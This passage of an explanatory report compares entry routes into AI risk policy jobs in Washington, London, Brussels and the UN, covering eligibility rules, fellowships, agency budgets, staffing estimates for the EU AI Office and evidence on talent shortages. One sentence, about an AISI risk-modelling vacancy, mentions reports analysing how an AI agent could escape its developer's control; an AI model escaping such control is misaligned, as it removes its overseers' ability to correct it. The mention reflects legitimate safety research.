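The German lawyer only just meets the AI Office's requirements for a legal officer. Her state examinations normally count as equivalent to a master's degree, and her two years of work involved investigations. The 2026 call has closed, but she can register in EPSO's database at any time and prepare for the AI law competition planned for December. She has to renew her registration every six months to stay visible to recruiters. If they invite her to the tests, she can take them in German. She would have 65 minutes to answer 40 reasoning questions and would need half marks to pass. A pass is valid for ten years. If she fails,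 she normally has to wait four months before trying again at that level.

Germany's UN scheme would also accept her degree. BFIO requires lawyers to have passed both state examinations unless they hold another master's, and it counts the practical training between the exams as work experience. That training lasts about two years, so with her two years at the firm she has about four, the most the scheme allows. Another year of practice would help her get into the AI Office but might make her too experienced for the UN scheme. Candidates must be German citizens, and BFIO conducts most of the 40-minute interview in German.

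Her competition law experience doesn't fit the ODET post, which asked for experience in international relations or public relations. Another German-funded post in the same round, on disarmament in Geneva, accepted two years of legal work, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *JPO-Programm* (2026). The round closed on 23 August, and the agency expects to advertise new posts in early January 2027. She can apply for two posts in each round, so she could choose one about AI and another that fits her experience.

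#### The American analyst

The American at the OECD qualifies for the analyst post because he spent two years at the think tank. Straight from his master's, he would not have had enough experience for that post, and his degree would have ruled him out of the Young Associates Programme. For people in that position, a think tank job or a paid fellowship is probably a better next step than another degree.

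AISI's strategy and policy jobs are closed to him because he doesn't meet the nationality rules, but a better-paid job there in risk modelling might not be. That vacancy was open to any nationality, paid at least £65,000 and didn't specify a degree. He could have made a credible application if he knew the technical literature well and his reports had analysed in detail how an AI agent could escape its developer's control. Reports comparing state laws wouldn't have been enough. He would also have had to move to Britain, and AISI preferred people who had already lived there for two years.

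An Irish passport through a grandparent would remove the citizenship barrier at the AI Office, but he would still need NARIC recognition of his American degree and either French or German at B2 or another EU language at C1. He can't use Germany's scheme to enter the UN, but he can apply for ordinary vacancies there. For example, UNICRI's *Current Vacancies* (2025) advertised a junior post in The Hague on AI and child exploitation through the UN's recruitment site, with a deadline of 20 January 2026.

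## How do these routes differ from those in Washington?

The American analyst would have had more routes to choose from at home. In Washington, a non-profit often pays a newcomer's salary for about a year while they work in a congressional office or a federal agency. Talos also pays for placements, but mostly at think tanks, whereas the largest American programmes place nearly all their fellows in government.

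### Fellowships that pay for government staff

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, runs the programme closest to AI risk policy work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the terms for 2027. Fellows with a PhD or at least three years' experience get $130,000 for 12 months and can renew for a second term. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience, pays $190,000 or more. Junior fellows get $78,000 a year for a six-month post, but can only work at think tanks. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits.

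Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about three months, then introduces them to possible hosts and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a host. Since 2022 Horizon has placed more than 80 people, and in 2026 it was training and placing another 35, according to its *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*.

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The figure has the same weakness as Talos's 70%. It also includes policy jobs in any field, such as biotechnology, whereas Talos counted only work on advanced AI.

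TechCongress places engineers and other technologists with members of Congress and committees. It sent 16 in January 2026 and planned to divide them equally between Democratic and Republican offices (TechCongress, 2026). Early-career fellows receive $73,500 a year and mid-career fellows $96,750, according to TechCongress. Much like permanent staff, they write memos, prepare hearings and advise on bills. More than 130 people have been fellows, and 35 have become congressional staff. Connor Sandagata, a 2025 fellow, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. About a third of former fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and the rest return to industry, mostly in policy jobs.

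The largest programme is one that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run since 1973. It had 148 fellows in 2025–26, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Most have a doctorate in science or engineering. Only six of the congressional fellows belonged to a special AI group, so most of the programme has little to do with AI risk.

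GovAI also runs a three-month research fellowship in Washington. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered $21,000, about 30% more than the London programme, but was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States.

### What closed in 2025 and 2026

The Presidential Management Fellows programme was the closest American equivalent of Britain's Fast Stream. President Jimmy Carter created it in 1977 to bring people with advanced degrees into federal agencies. Fellows worked for two years and could then move into permanent posts.

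President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows Program in February 2025. By March, the government had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to AP's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management's notice, *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025), abolished the programme's rules that August. Fewer than 650 fellows remained by then, and they had to qualify for another federal post by July 2026 or leave. The 2025 finalists never learned who had been chosen, because the Office cancelled the announcement.

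The Office argued that agencies could recruit graduates through their other hiring powers, and expected to save about $1.8 million a year. That is a small saving for ending a route that led to permanent jobs, which the outside fellowships don't promise. The number of fellows who worked on AI is unknown, so the loss to AI risk policy may have been small.

Other federal routes survived. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which inspired the Downing Street fellowship of 2021, placed 17 technologists for a year in ten agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests AI models. The government also began recruiting for a new US Tech Force. At a congressional hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how it could recruit after firing technologists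 who were now "very nervous about working in government", PYMNTS reported.

TechCongress's *AI Security Fellowship* describes a scheme to place people in federal agencies to help carry out President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it is unclear what became of the placements.

### Borrowed staff, special pay and political appointments

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government or certain non-profits, normally for up to two years. The person can stay on the home employer's payroll while the agency covers some or all of the cost. This resembles secondment to the Commission, except that the Commission's seconded experts mostly come from governments. According to Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, Princeton University offered comparable placements in mid-2025.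 Fellows would spend a year in a federal or state agency and earn $130,000 to $180,000, but they needed an advanced degree and at least seven years' experience.

Agencies can also pay some specialists more than the general federal scale allows. That scale reached $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. AISI's maximum of about $193,000 is almost the same, but the British government needed a large allowance to reach it. The Institute for Progress recommends that NIST use its special pay powers for senior AI researchers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the federal ceiling, even with special powers, at around $250,000.

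Political appointment matters far more in Washington than in London. A president fills roughly 4,000 posts, about 1,300 of which need the Senate's approval, while a British government has at most about 150 special advisers. Many American appointees, unlike special advisers, also manage staff and budgets. Those working on AI include Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump made his AI czar in October 2026. The science office had only 24 full-time posts in the 2025 financial year, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so each appointee there has a lot of influence. Most political appointees leave when the presidency changes hands.

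### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart of AISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its older initials are still more familiar.

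CAISI is smaller than AISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its budget as $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Transformer's figure for CAISI is higher because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer also reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI still had about 250 people, CAISI had about 80 at most.

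Federal agencies normally hire only US citizens for ordinary civil service posts. It isn't clear which CAISI jobs also need security clearance, but those that involve working with the intelligence agencies or on weapons risks probably do, and non-citizens can't normally get clearance. AISI can therefore recruit an American engineer more easily than CAISI can recruit a British one.

CAISI has still attracted good researchers. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director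 became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

In June the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In October the White House planned to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Two former officials told AP the next month that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear political interference with test results, while others think that closeness to the president could bring more money. For a researcher choosing between London and Washington, the ban on publishing probably matters more than the ties to the White House, since published work helps researchers get their next job.

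The effect of the federal job cuts on CAISI is harder to measure. AP mentions departures without saying how many people left or why. Members of Congress have raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to NIST, but neither figure is specific to CAISI. The administration wants to spend more on CAISI. Kratsios told Congress in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for it. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. A House bill would give it $20 million and put its role into law, which might make its jobs feel safer.

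### The three capitals compared

This table covers the usual routes for newcomers in each capital. Pay is before tax, and British salaries are converted to dollars at May 2026 exchange rates.

| | Washington | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the newcomer | Often a non-profit, for up to two years | Usually the employer | The employer, or Talos at a think tank |
| Who may apply | Citizens for most government jobs; green card holders for some fellowships | Almost any nationality for most AISI technical jobs; British, Commonwealth and some other applicants for the rest | EU citizens for nearly all official posts |
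| Time from application to first post | About 10 months (Horizon); at least 14 weeks (TechCongress) | No published average | 4 to 15 months (AI Office contracts); about two years or more (permanent officials) |
| Pay | $73,500 to $190,000 or more (fellows) | $59,000 to $91,000 (policy); $87,000 to $193,000 (AISI technical) | $55,000 to $120,000 (AI Office), with little tax |
| Security | Fellowships last 6 to 24 months | Permanent posts, though AISI also uses fixed terms | Contracts of one year, extendable to six; officials are permanent |
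| Role of the legislature | Hosts fellows, sets agency budgets and approves senior appointees | Questions ministers but plays little part in hiring | MEPs hire their own assistants; Parliament shares control of the budget |

The pay gap is widest for policy staff. Wildeford noted that AISI advertised in mid-2025 for an analyst to help government prepare for very powerful AI, on a 24-month contract open only to UK nationals. The salary was £44,195 to £48,620. The top of that range was about $10,000 less than Horizon was then offering its junior fellows.

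### Why Congress takes so many fellows

AAAS and TechCongress together supplied 54 fellows to Congress for 2025–26. Horizon sends others, and so do older programmes outside technology. The American Political Science Association's roster (APSA, 2025) includes political scientists, health specialists and federal employees. The Knauss fellowship has a separate group for Congress (New Jersey Sea Grant, *2027 Knauss Fellowship Summary for Applicants*, 2026). The British and European parliaments have nothing on this scale. Westminster's science office takes some doctoral students for about three months, but they mostly write briefings for all MPs instead of working for one politician.

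One reason the routes differ is that members of Congress write laws themselves. A senator who wants a bill on AI incidents needs staff to draft it and later to judge whether a company's objections make technical sense. In Britain, government departments draft most laws, so a backbench MP has less use for a machine learning specialist. The European Parliament rewrites laws in detail but doesn't formally propose them, and MEPs can already pay assistants from their allowances.

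Staff limits also make fellows attractive. A member of the US House can employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who cover everything from farm policy to constituents' lost passports. A fellow paid by someone else doesn't count toward that limit or use the office's budget.

Congress has also had decades to get used to hosting fellows. AAAS alone has more than 4,000 former fellows, some of whom now work in the offices that host new ones. Congressional ethics rules allow outside organisations to pay for fellows under certain conditions. TechCongress fellows must follow the same rules as House and Senate employees and declare that they have no conflict of interest, according to the programme's *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

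Those safeguards don't remove the donor's influence over who becomes a fellow. Coefficient Giving, Talos's main funder, has also funded Horizon. A congressional office can turn down any candidate, but it can choose only from those Horizon has selected.

### Are European routes slower?

Hiring for permanent jobs in the EU institutions has been slower than in US federal agencies. The EU's 2019 graduate competition took more than two years, while federal agencies took roughly 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023, before the cuts to the federal workforce.

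Fellowships in Washington don't clearly get newcomers into work faster than the routes into Brussels. Someone who applied to Horizon by the deadline of 30 August 2026 would normally start work in summer 2027. AAAS opened applications for its 2026–27 fellowships on 1 September 2025, about a year before they began, according to Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), and security clearances can delay some of its fellows further. In Brussels, the EU AI Office's call closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that start between January and December 2027, and a Talos fellow can reach a think tank about six months after applying.

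TechCongress is quicker. It chooses its fellows in eight to ten weeks, and they start in January and spend about six weeks training and finding an office. Horizon also has an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to place people with policy experience in federal offices as soon as possible. Both cases suggest that speed depends on the type of post and the applicant's experience as much as on the continent where the post is based.

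American critics make the same complaints about federal hiring that European critics make about Brussels. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, calls federal hiring "slow and bureaucratic", but the institute is campaigning for reform and does not compare the US with Europe. There is no published average hiring time for AISI or the AI Office, so a precise comparison is impossible.

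### Do networks matter more in Washington?

American programmes spend much of their time on introductions. TechCongress holds a launch event where fellows meet the staff who might host them. Horizon's three-day workshop in August 2026 was to include meetings with senior people in the administration, Congress and think tanks, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). An intern wrote in an article for TechCongress that "policy careers are built on relationships". The intern had just entered the field and was not comparing Washington with other capitals.

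The best evidence for the belief comes from hiring law. Members of Congress choose their own staff and presidents choose thousands of officials without having to show that they picked the best candidate, whereas a British department has to show this when it fills a policy job by open competition.

But Washington's fellowships reduce the need for contacts at the start. TechCongress removes names from applications before the first review and doesn't ask for letters of recommendation. It also pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented group, so that personal networks bring in people from outside the usual circles. Contacts become important when fellows look for a host, but by then the programme has introduced them to many of the people they need.

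Personal contacts also matter in Europe, where MEPs choose their assistants just as freely, and Hogarth and de Zoete owed their first AI posts to Sunak. How much contacts matter therefore seems to depend more on whether a job is in a parliamentary office or filled through a civil service competition than on whether it is in Washington or Brussels. Nobody appears to have measured how often contacts decide such appointments in either city.

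Ties to AI companies carry more risk in Washington. Burns's years at Anthropic made him a strong candidate to test its rivals' models, but they also contributed to his losing the job. AISI has hired several people from the same companies, and none is known to have lost a post because of a former employer.

### Moves across the Atlantic since 2025

Few moves between the two systems are documented, apart from Irving's return to California and Leung's part-time fellowship at Stanford. AP did not report where the people who left CAISI went.

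The 2025 job cuts gave American officials a reason to look abroad, but AISI doesn't publish its applicants' nationalities, so any increase in American applications is undocumented.

Some American employers were open to hiring Europeans. In mid-2025 Wildeford listed jobs for non-Americans at his think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, at the research organisation RAND and at the Center for a New American Security. His institute offered researchers $81,000 to $220,000 and let them work remotely from most countries. It is unknown how many Europeans took these jobs. Europeans can also work for American AI companies without emigrating, as Sunak does for Anthropic.

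## Where is talent scarcest, and is the shortage one of people or of posts?

American employers recruit from the same small group of Europeans as the EU AI Office, and people in the field often call the result a talent shortage. The phrase can mean that too few people can do the work, that there are too few funded posts for those who can, that pay is too low to attract them, or that hiring is so slow that they take other jobs first. These problems need different remedies. For example, another master's course in AI governance would do little for an office that has no money for more staff.

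### What would show each kind of shortage

Suppose the AI Office wants someone who can test whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. If it matched an AI company's pay, decided within two weeks and still found nobody suitable, there would be too few people with the skill. If four good candidates reached the final interview for one job, and the three who were turned down were still looking for similar work a year later, there would be too few posts. If the problem were low pay, candidates would refuse offers, and if it were slow hiring, they would withdraw before the Office decided.

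Employers could settle much of this by publishing how many applicants met their criteria, how many withdrew or refused an offer, and how long each post took to fill. Neither AISI nor the AI Office appears to publish such figures, so outsiders have to rely on estimates, surveys and individual stories.

The problems are also hard to separate. Many of the few European experts Siddhi Pal of Interface described to Transformer have moved to the United States or live in European cities other than Brussels, but they still hold EU passports. Some might come to Brussels for more money, and others might work for the Office from Barcelona if the Commission let them. Pal gave no figures for how many people either change would attract.

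András Baneth's three conditions (a rare specialism, European citizenship and willingness to live in Brussels) together shrink the pool quickly. For example, with invented numbers, if 1,000 people in the world could do a certain job, a fifth of them were EU citizens and one in ten of those would move to Brussels, the Office would have 20 people to choose from, and the salary might put off some of them.

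### How many people does the AI Office need?

In February 2024 Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's digital department, expected the EU's AI Office to have a staff of about 100, according to ERA Portal Austria (2024). He said the Office would work with the department's supercomputing branch and with the teams that enforce the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, which already employed experts in algorithms. By May the planned staff had grown to more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

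That December, the German MEP Axel Voss asked for far more in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). He wanted over 200 people in units A.2 and A.3 by the end of 2025. Henna Virkkunen had promised that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would reach 200 by then, and he wanted the Commission to show the same ambition for AI. He also pointed out that the British institute seemed to have over 150 staff, five times as many as the 30 or so people he counted working on the AI Act.

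The comparison with Britain is loose. Voss set the whole British institute against about a third of the AI Office's 85 staff, and the institute does research and has no law to enforce. The platform team is a better comparison because it is also a regulator, but it supervises different companies under a different law. Voss listed the kinds of expertise the Office would need but did not estimate how much work there was for each.

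Lawfare gave no calculation for Pour Demain's figure of 160. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had sent the Commission an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030. The matching number and date suggest that the letter borrowed Pour Demain's estimate, so it probably isn't independent support for that figure. AI Founders neither names the eight organisations nor explains the figure.

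Another open letter, from July, asked the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs signed it, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. CERNAI mentions no staffing figure in its account of the letter.

The figure of over 150 has the weakest support. It appears in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article from Dagens PS, which cites an AI researcher called Théophile Touzet for an estimate that about 35 people supervise the most capable models. The article then says, without a clear source, that the job will probably take more than 150. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes the same figure of 35 to Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, so the Swedish article may have got her first name wrong. She concluded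 in that interview that the Office should concentrate its few people on the small number of companies with the most capable models.

| Estimate | Staff | Who it covers | How the number was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola, February 2024 | About 100 | Whole Office | Not explained; he expected to share experts with other teams |
| Commission, May 2024 | More than 140 | Whole Office | Not explained |
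| Voss, December 2024 | Over 200 by the end of 2025 | Units A.2 and A.3 | Comparison with the platform team and the British institute |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | At least 160 by 2030 | Supervision of general-purpose AI models | Not explained in Lawfare |
| Eight think tanks, 2026 | 160 by 2030 | Enforcement staff | Probably taken from Pour Demain |
| Dagens PS, August 2026 | Over 150 | Supervision of the most capable models | Not explained |

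The number of staff the Office needs can be estimated from the number of developers and models. Suppose ten companies make the most capable models, and the Office gives each a permanent team of a lawyer, an operations specialist and three testers, which takes 50 people. If the companies release 20 important models a year, and six people spend three months testing each one, testing takes another 30. With 20 more people for guidelines, complaints and smaller developers, the total is 100. If releases double, the total is 130, and if each company also gets a team of eight, it is 160. These inputs are invented, but they make Pour Demain's figure look reasonable for an Office that wants to test every important model itself. An Office that mostly reads documents and reacts to complaints could manage with far fewer.

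The estimates may also be out of date. In 2026 the EU gave the Office further duties, including the supervision of AI systems that companies build on their own models. Voss made his estimate before these duties existed, and Pour Demain's covers only the models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Office planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Soares reports that by July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The Office may have hired some of the 53 by then, or the Commission may have dropped some of the posts.

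The Office was behind its hiring targets for its first two years. The money for those jobs was presumably available, so the delay must have come from a lack of suitable people, low pay or slow hiring.

The shortage is now turning into one of posts. Even if the Commission hires all 38, the two enforcement units will be about 50 people short of Pour Demain's figure of 160, and the Commission hasn't announced funding for another 50. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 20 people a year to these two units, as well as replacing everyone who leaves.

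### What employers report

Surveys of employers could show whether other organisations have the same difficulty, but employers reported a European gap in only one of them. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations which people were hardest to find. They named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

The organisation again published no counts, so readers can't tell whether three leaders mentioned Europeans or thirty. It also published no response rate or list of respondents, and it's unclear whether any of the 38 ran a public body. If most ran non-profits, they may have wanted Europeans for their own policy teams and had no view on the AI Office's vacancies.

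Respondents thought that one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and that this could include legal work or contributing to public consultations. Thousands of European officials and lawyers have that much. If employers still can't find candidates, these people are probably not applying, perhaps because they don't know the jobs exist or assume they need a technical degree.

In the last three months of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS Program, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, funding organisations and government bodies. Interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with money to spend hire slowly and choose people who need little supervision.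 They trust a reference from a colleague they know more than a degree or a publication. Some larger organisations had seniors with time to supervise, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

Interviewees said the main gap in policy work was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills don't know which agencies exist, how they regulate or how officials make policy. Interviewees recommended involving these candidates in real policy processes, for example at a government agency or a think tank, because writing a policy paper alone teaches them little about institutions.

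These interviews are weaker evidence about Europe than about the field in general. One person conducted all 23 and summarised his impressions, few of the interviews concerned governance, and the results don't separate Europe from the United States. One of the report's examples of what candidates fail to understand is the difference between Congress and the executive branch. A German engineer who has never read an EU regulation probably has a similar problem, but that is a guess. MATS Research also trains people for these jobs and raises money for that training, which gives it a reason to look for gaps that training can fill.

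### What job adverts add

Job adverts cover far more employers than either survey does. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for AI safety and security jobs at 540 organisations. The board's staff tag each advert with the main skills the job requires. About 43% were tagged research and 24% policy, including 414 adverts with both tags.

Public institutions placed 386 of these adverts, about one in ten. AISI placed 215 of them, and the other 171 came mostly from British and American bodies, with a few from the EU, its member states, Singapore and Australia. Nobody has published a separate count for Brussels, but it must be small.

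About three-quarters of the 171 job adverts from government bodies other than AISI were tagged as policy, compared with 39% of AISI's. Only 20 of the 171 (12%) required software engineering, compared with a third of AISI's. These bodies therefore seem to advertise mostly for people who can write policy, although the debate about scarcity is largely about engineers. Some may have stopped advertising for engineers because they can't pay them enough.

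The board doesn't show whether anyone suitable applied, and it leaves out private hiring rounds and jobs its staff didn't think important enough to list. It also counts expressions of interest. It probably understates European demand, because one entry can cover many jobs. A call like the AI Office's for about 40 contract agents would count the same as a single vacancy at a think tank.

### Signs of a surplus

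Applicant numbers seem to contradict the talk of a shortage.

| Opening | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU graduate competition, 2026 | 174,727 | 1,490 | 117 |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | More than 2,600 | 40 | At least 65 |
| Talos Fellowship, spring 2025 | Nearly 1,000 | 20 | About 50 |
| Advisory Forum on the AI Act | More than 700 | 174 | At least 4 |

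Few of these people were competing for a paid job in AI risk policy. The EU graduates applied to work on any subject, and panel and forum members keep their existing employers. Some people apply to several fellowships in the same season, so a total would count them more than once. Talos is the closest to an entry-level job, but its short application form attracts people with little chance of getting in.

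The number of good candidates whom nobody hires would be better evidence than the number who apply. EU reserve lists come close to measuring it, because everyone on them has passed the tests. If Kiorri and Yilmaz are right that only about 750 of the 1,490 successful graduates will get permanent posts, about half the people the EU judged suitable will not get one. The list of 240 AI specialists will be a much better test in 2027. If too few candidates pass to fill it, the EU lacks people with the knowledge it tests. If the list fills and most of the names are still on it two years later, the institutions lack posts or don't want the people their test selects.

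Some juniors struggle to find a first job. Some Talos alumni go on to a second fellowship, and a reader of the MATS Research report asked where juniors could gain experience in a part of the field with more room for them. Neither example shows how common the problem is. The report predicts that it will get worse for some juniors. Interviewees expected employers to need fewer of them for routine technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than beginners do.

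A shortage of senior staff can create a surplus of junior candidates. If a team lead can supervise four new researchers, a year without a lead means four fewer junior jobs. Training more beginners that year increases the number of applicants without jobs.

### Ranking the gaps

The ranking below orders talent gaps by how strong the evidence is that an employer with money can't find the person it wants. Gaps that come mainly from a lack of posts therefore rank low, even when the unmet need may be large.

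| Rank | Gap | What seems to be missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical staff with EU citizenship | People who will accept Brussels and its pay | Moderate |
| 2 | Senior managers and research supervisors | People | Moderate, little of it European |
| 3 | Lawyers who understand models | Unclear | Weak |
| 4 | Technical staff at national authorities | Posts so far, people later | Weak |
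| 5 | UN bodies and poorer countries | Posts | Good for the UN, almost none for poorer countries |

Technical staff rank as the scarcest, based on the European citizens in the 80,000 Hours survey, the experts who spoke to Transformer, and the AI Office's missed targets. Outside contractors cannot easily replace them because, according to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff.

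It is less clear how much higher pay would help. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because they can't carry out its other proposals without technical staff. Paying 38 specialists $1 million each would cost about €32 million a year. The whole AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer took from the same think tank. But AISI recruited its researchers for far less, so a public employer doesn't have to match the companies. AISI also had looser nationality rules and more money than the AI Office and, in the words of its chair, Ian Hogarth, could act like "great startups within government". Because it had all these advantages at once, its success doesn't show which one the AI Office most needs to copy.

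Senior people are the next scarcest. The 80,000 Hours respondents wanted chiefs of staff who can build an organisation, while those who spoke to MATS Research wanted researchers who can spot a flaw in a junior colleague's experiment. The adverts fit the first description better. Of 349 leadership jobs on the board, 52% required management skills and 34% policy skills, but under 9% required research skills. An institution needs both kinds of skill and will seldom find them in one person, and someone who runs a budget well may be unable to help a team decide which tests to trust.

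The clearest European case of a shortage of senior staff is the AI Office's long search for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Centre for Future Generations had argued in 2024 that the Office needed experience of leading AI companies at every level, "from scientific advisors to policy officers". Even a small shortage of senior staff matters, because it also limits how many juniors an office can take.

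Lawyers who understand AI models may be scarce, but hardly anyone has checked. The employers surveyed didn't name them among the hardest people to find, and only 44 of the 3,654 adverts were tagged legal, and 27 of those were also tagged policy. The AI Office still needs them for its regulation unit. Supply should grow without any special programme, because law firms now advise companies on the AI Act and train junior lawyers in the process. The EU's AI law competition, due to open in December 2026, should give the first real count of applicants.

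National authorities can put off much of their hiring until the high-risk rules apply, so for now they mostly lack posts. Ireland's AI office is the best-documented case. Demand could rise sharply afterwards. If each of the 27 member states wanted just five people able to examine a model, they would need 135 in total, more than three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit, and they would be recruiting from the same EU citizens. Many recruits would also have to work in the national language, so an Estonian authority would have far fewer candidates than a German one.

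At the UN, the evidence points to a shortage of posts, because member states refused to fund new ones for the digital technologies office and then cut thousands of others. Most governments in poorer countries have no AI safety institute. Neither survey reports separate findings for these countries, and the public employers on the job board are almost all in rich ones. That makes it impossible to say whether Kenya, for instance, has too few specialists or no office to employ them. Surveys of hiring managers also miss people who are barred from applying, such as a Kenyan lawyer who can't sit the UN examination because of his nationality.
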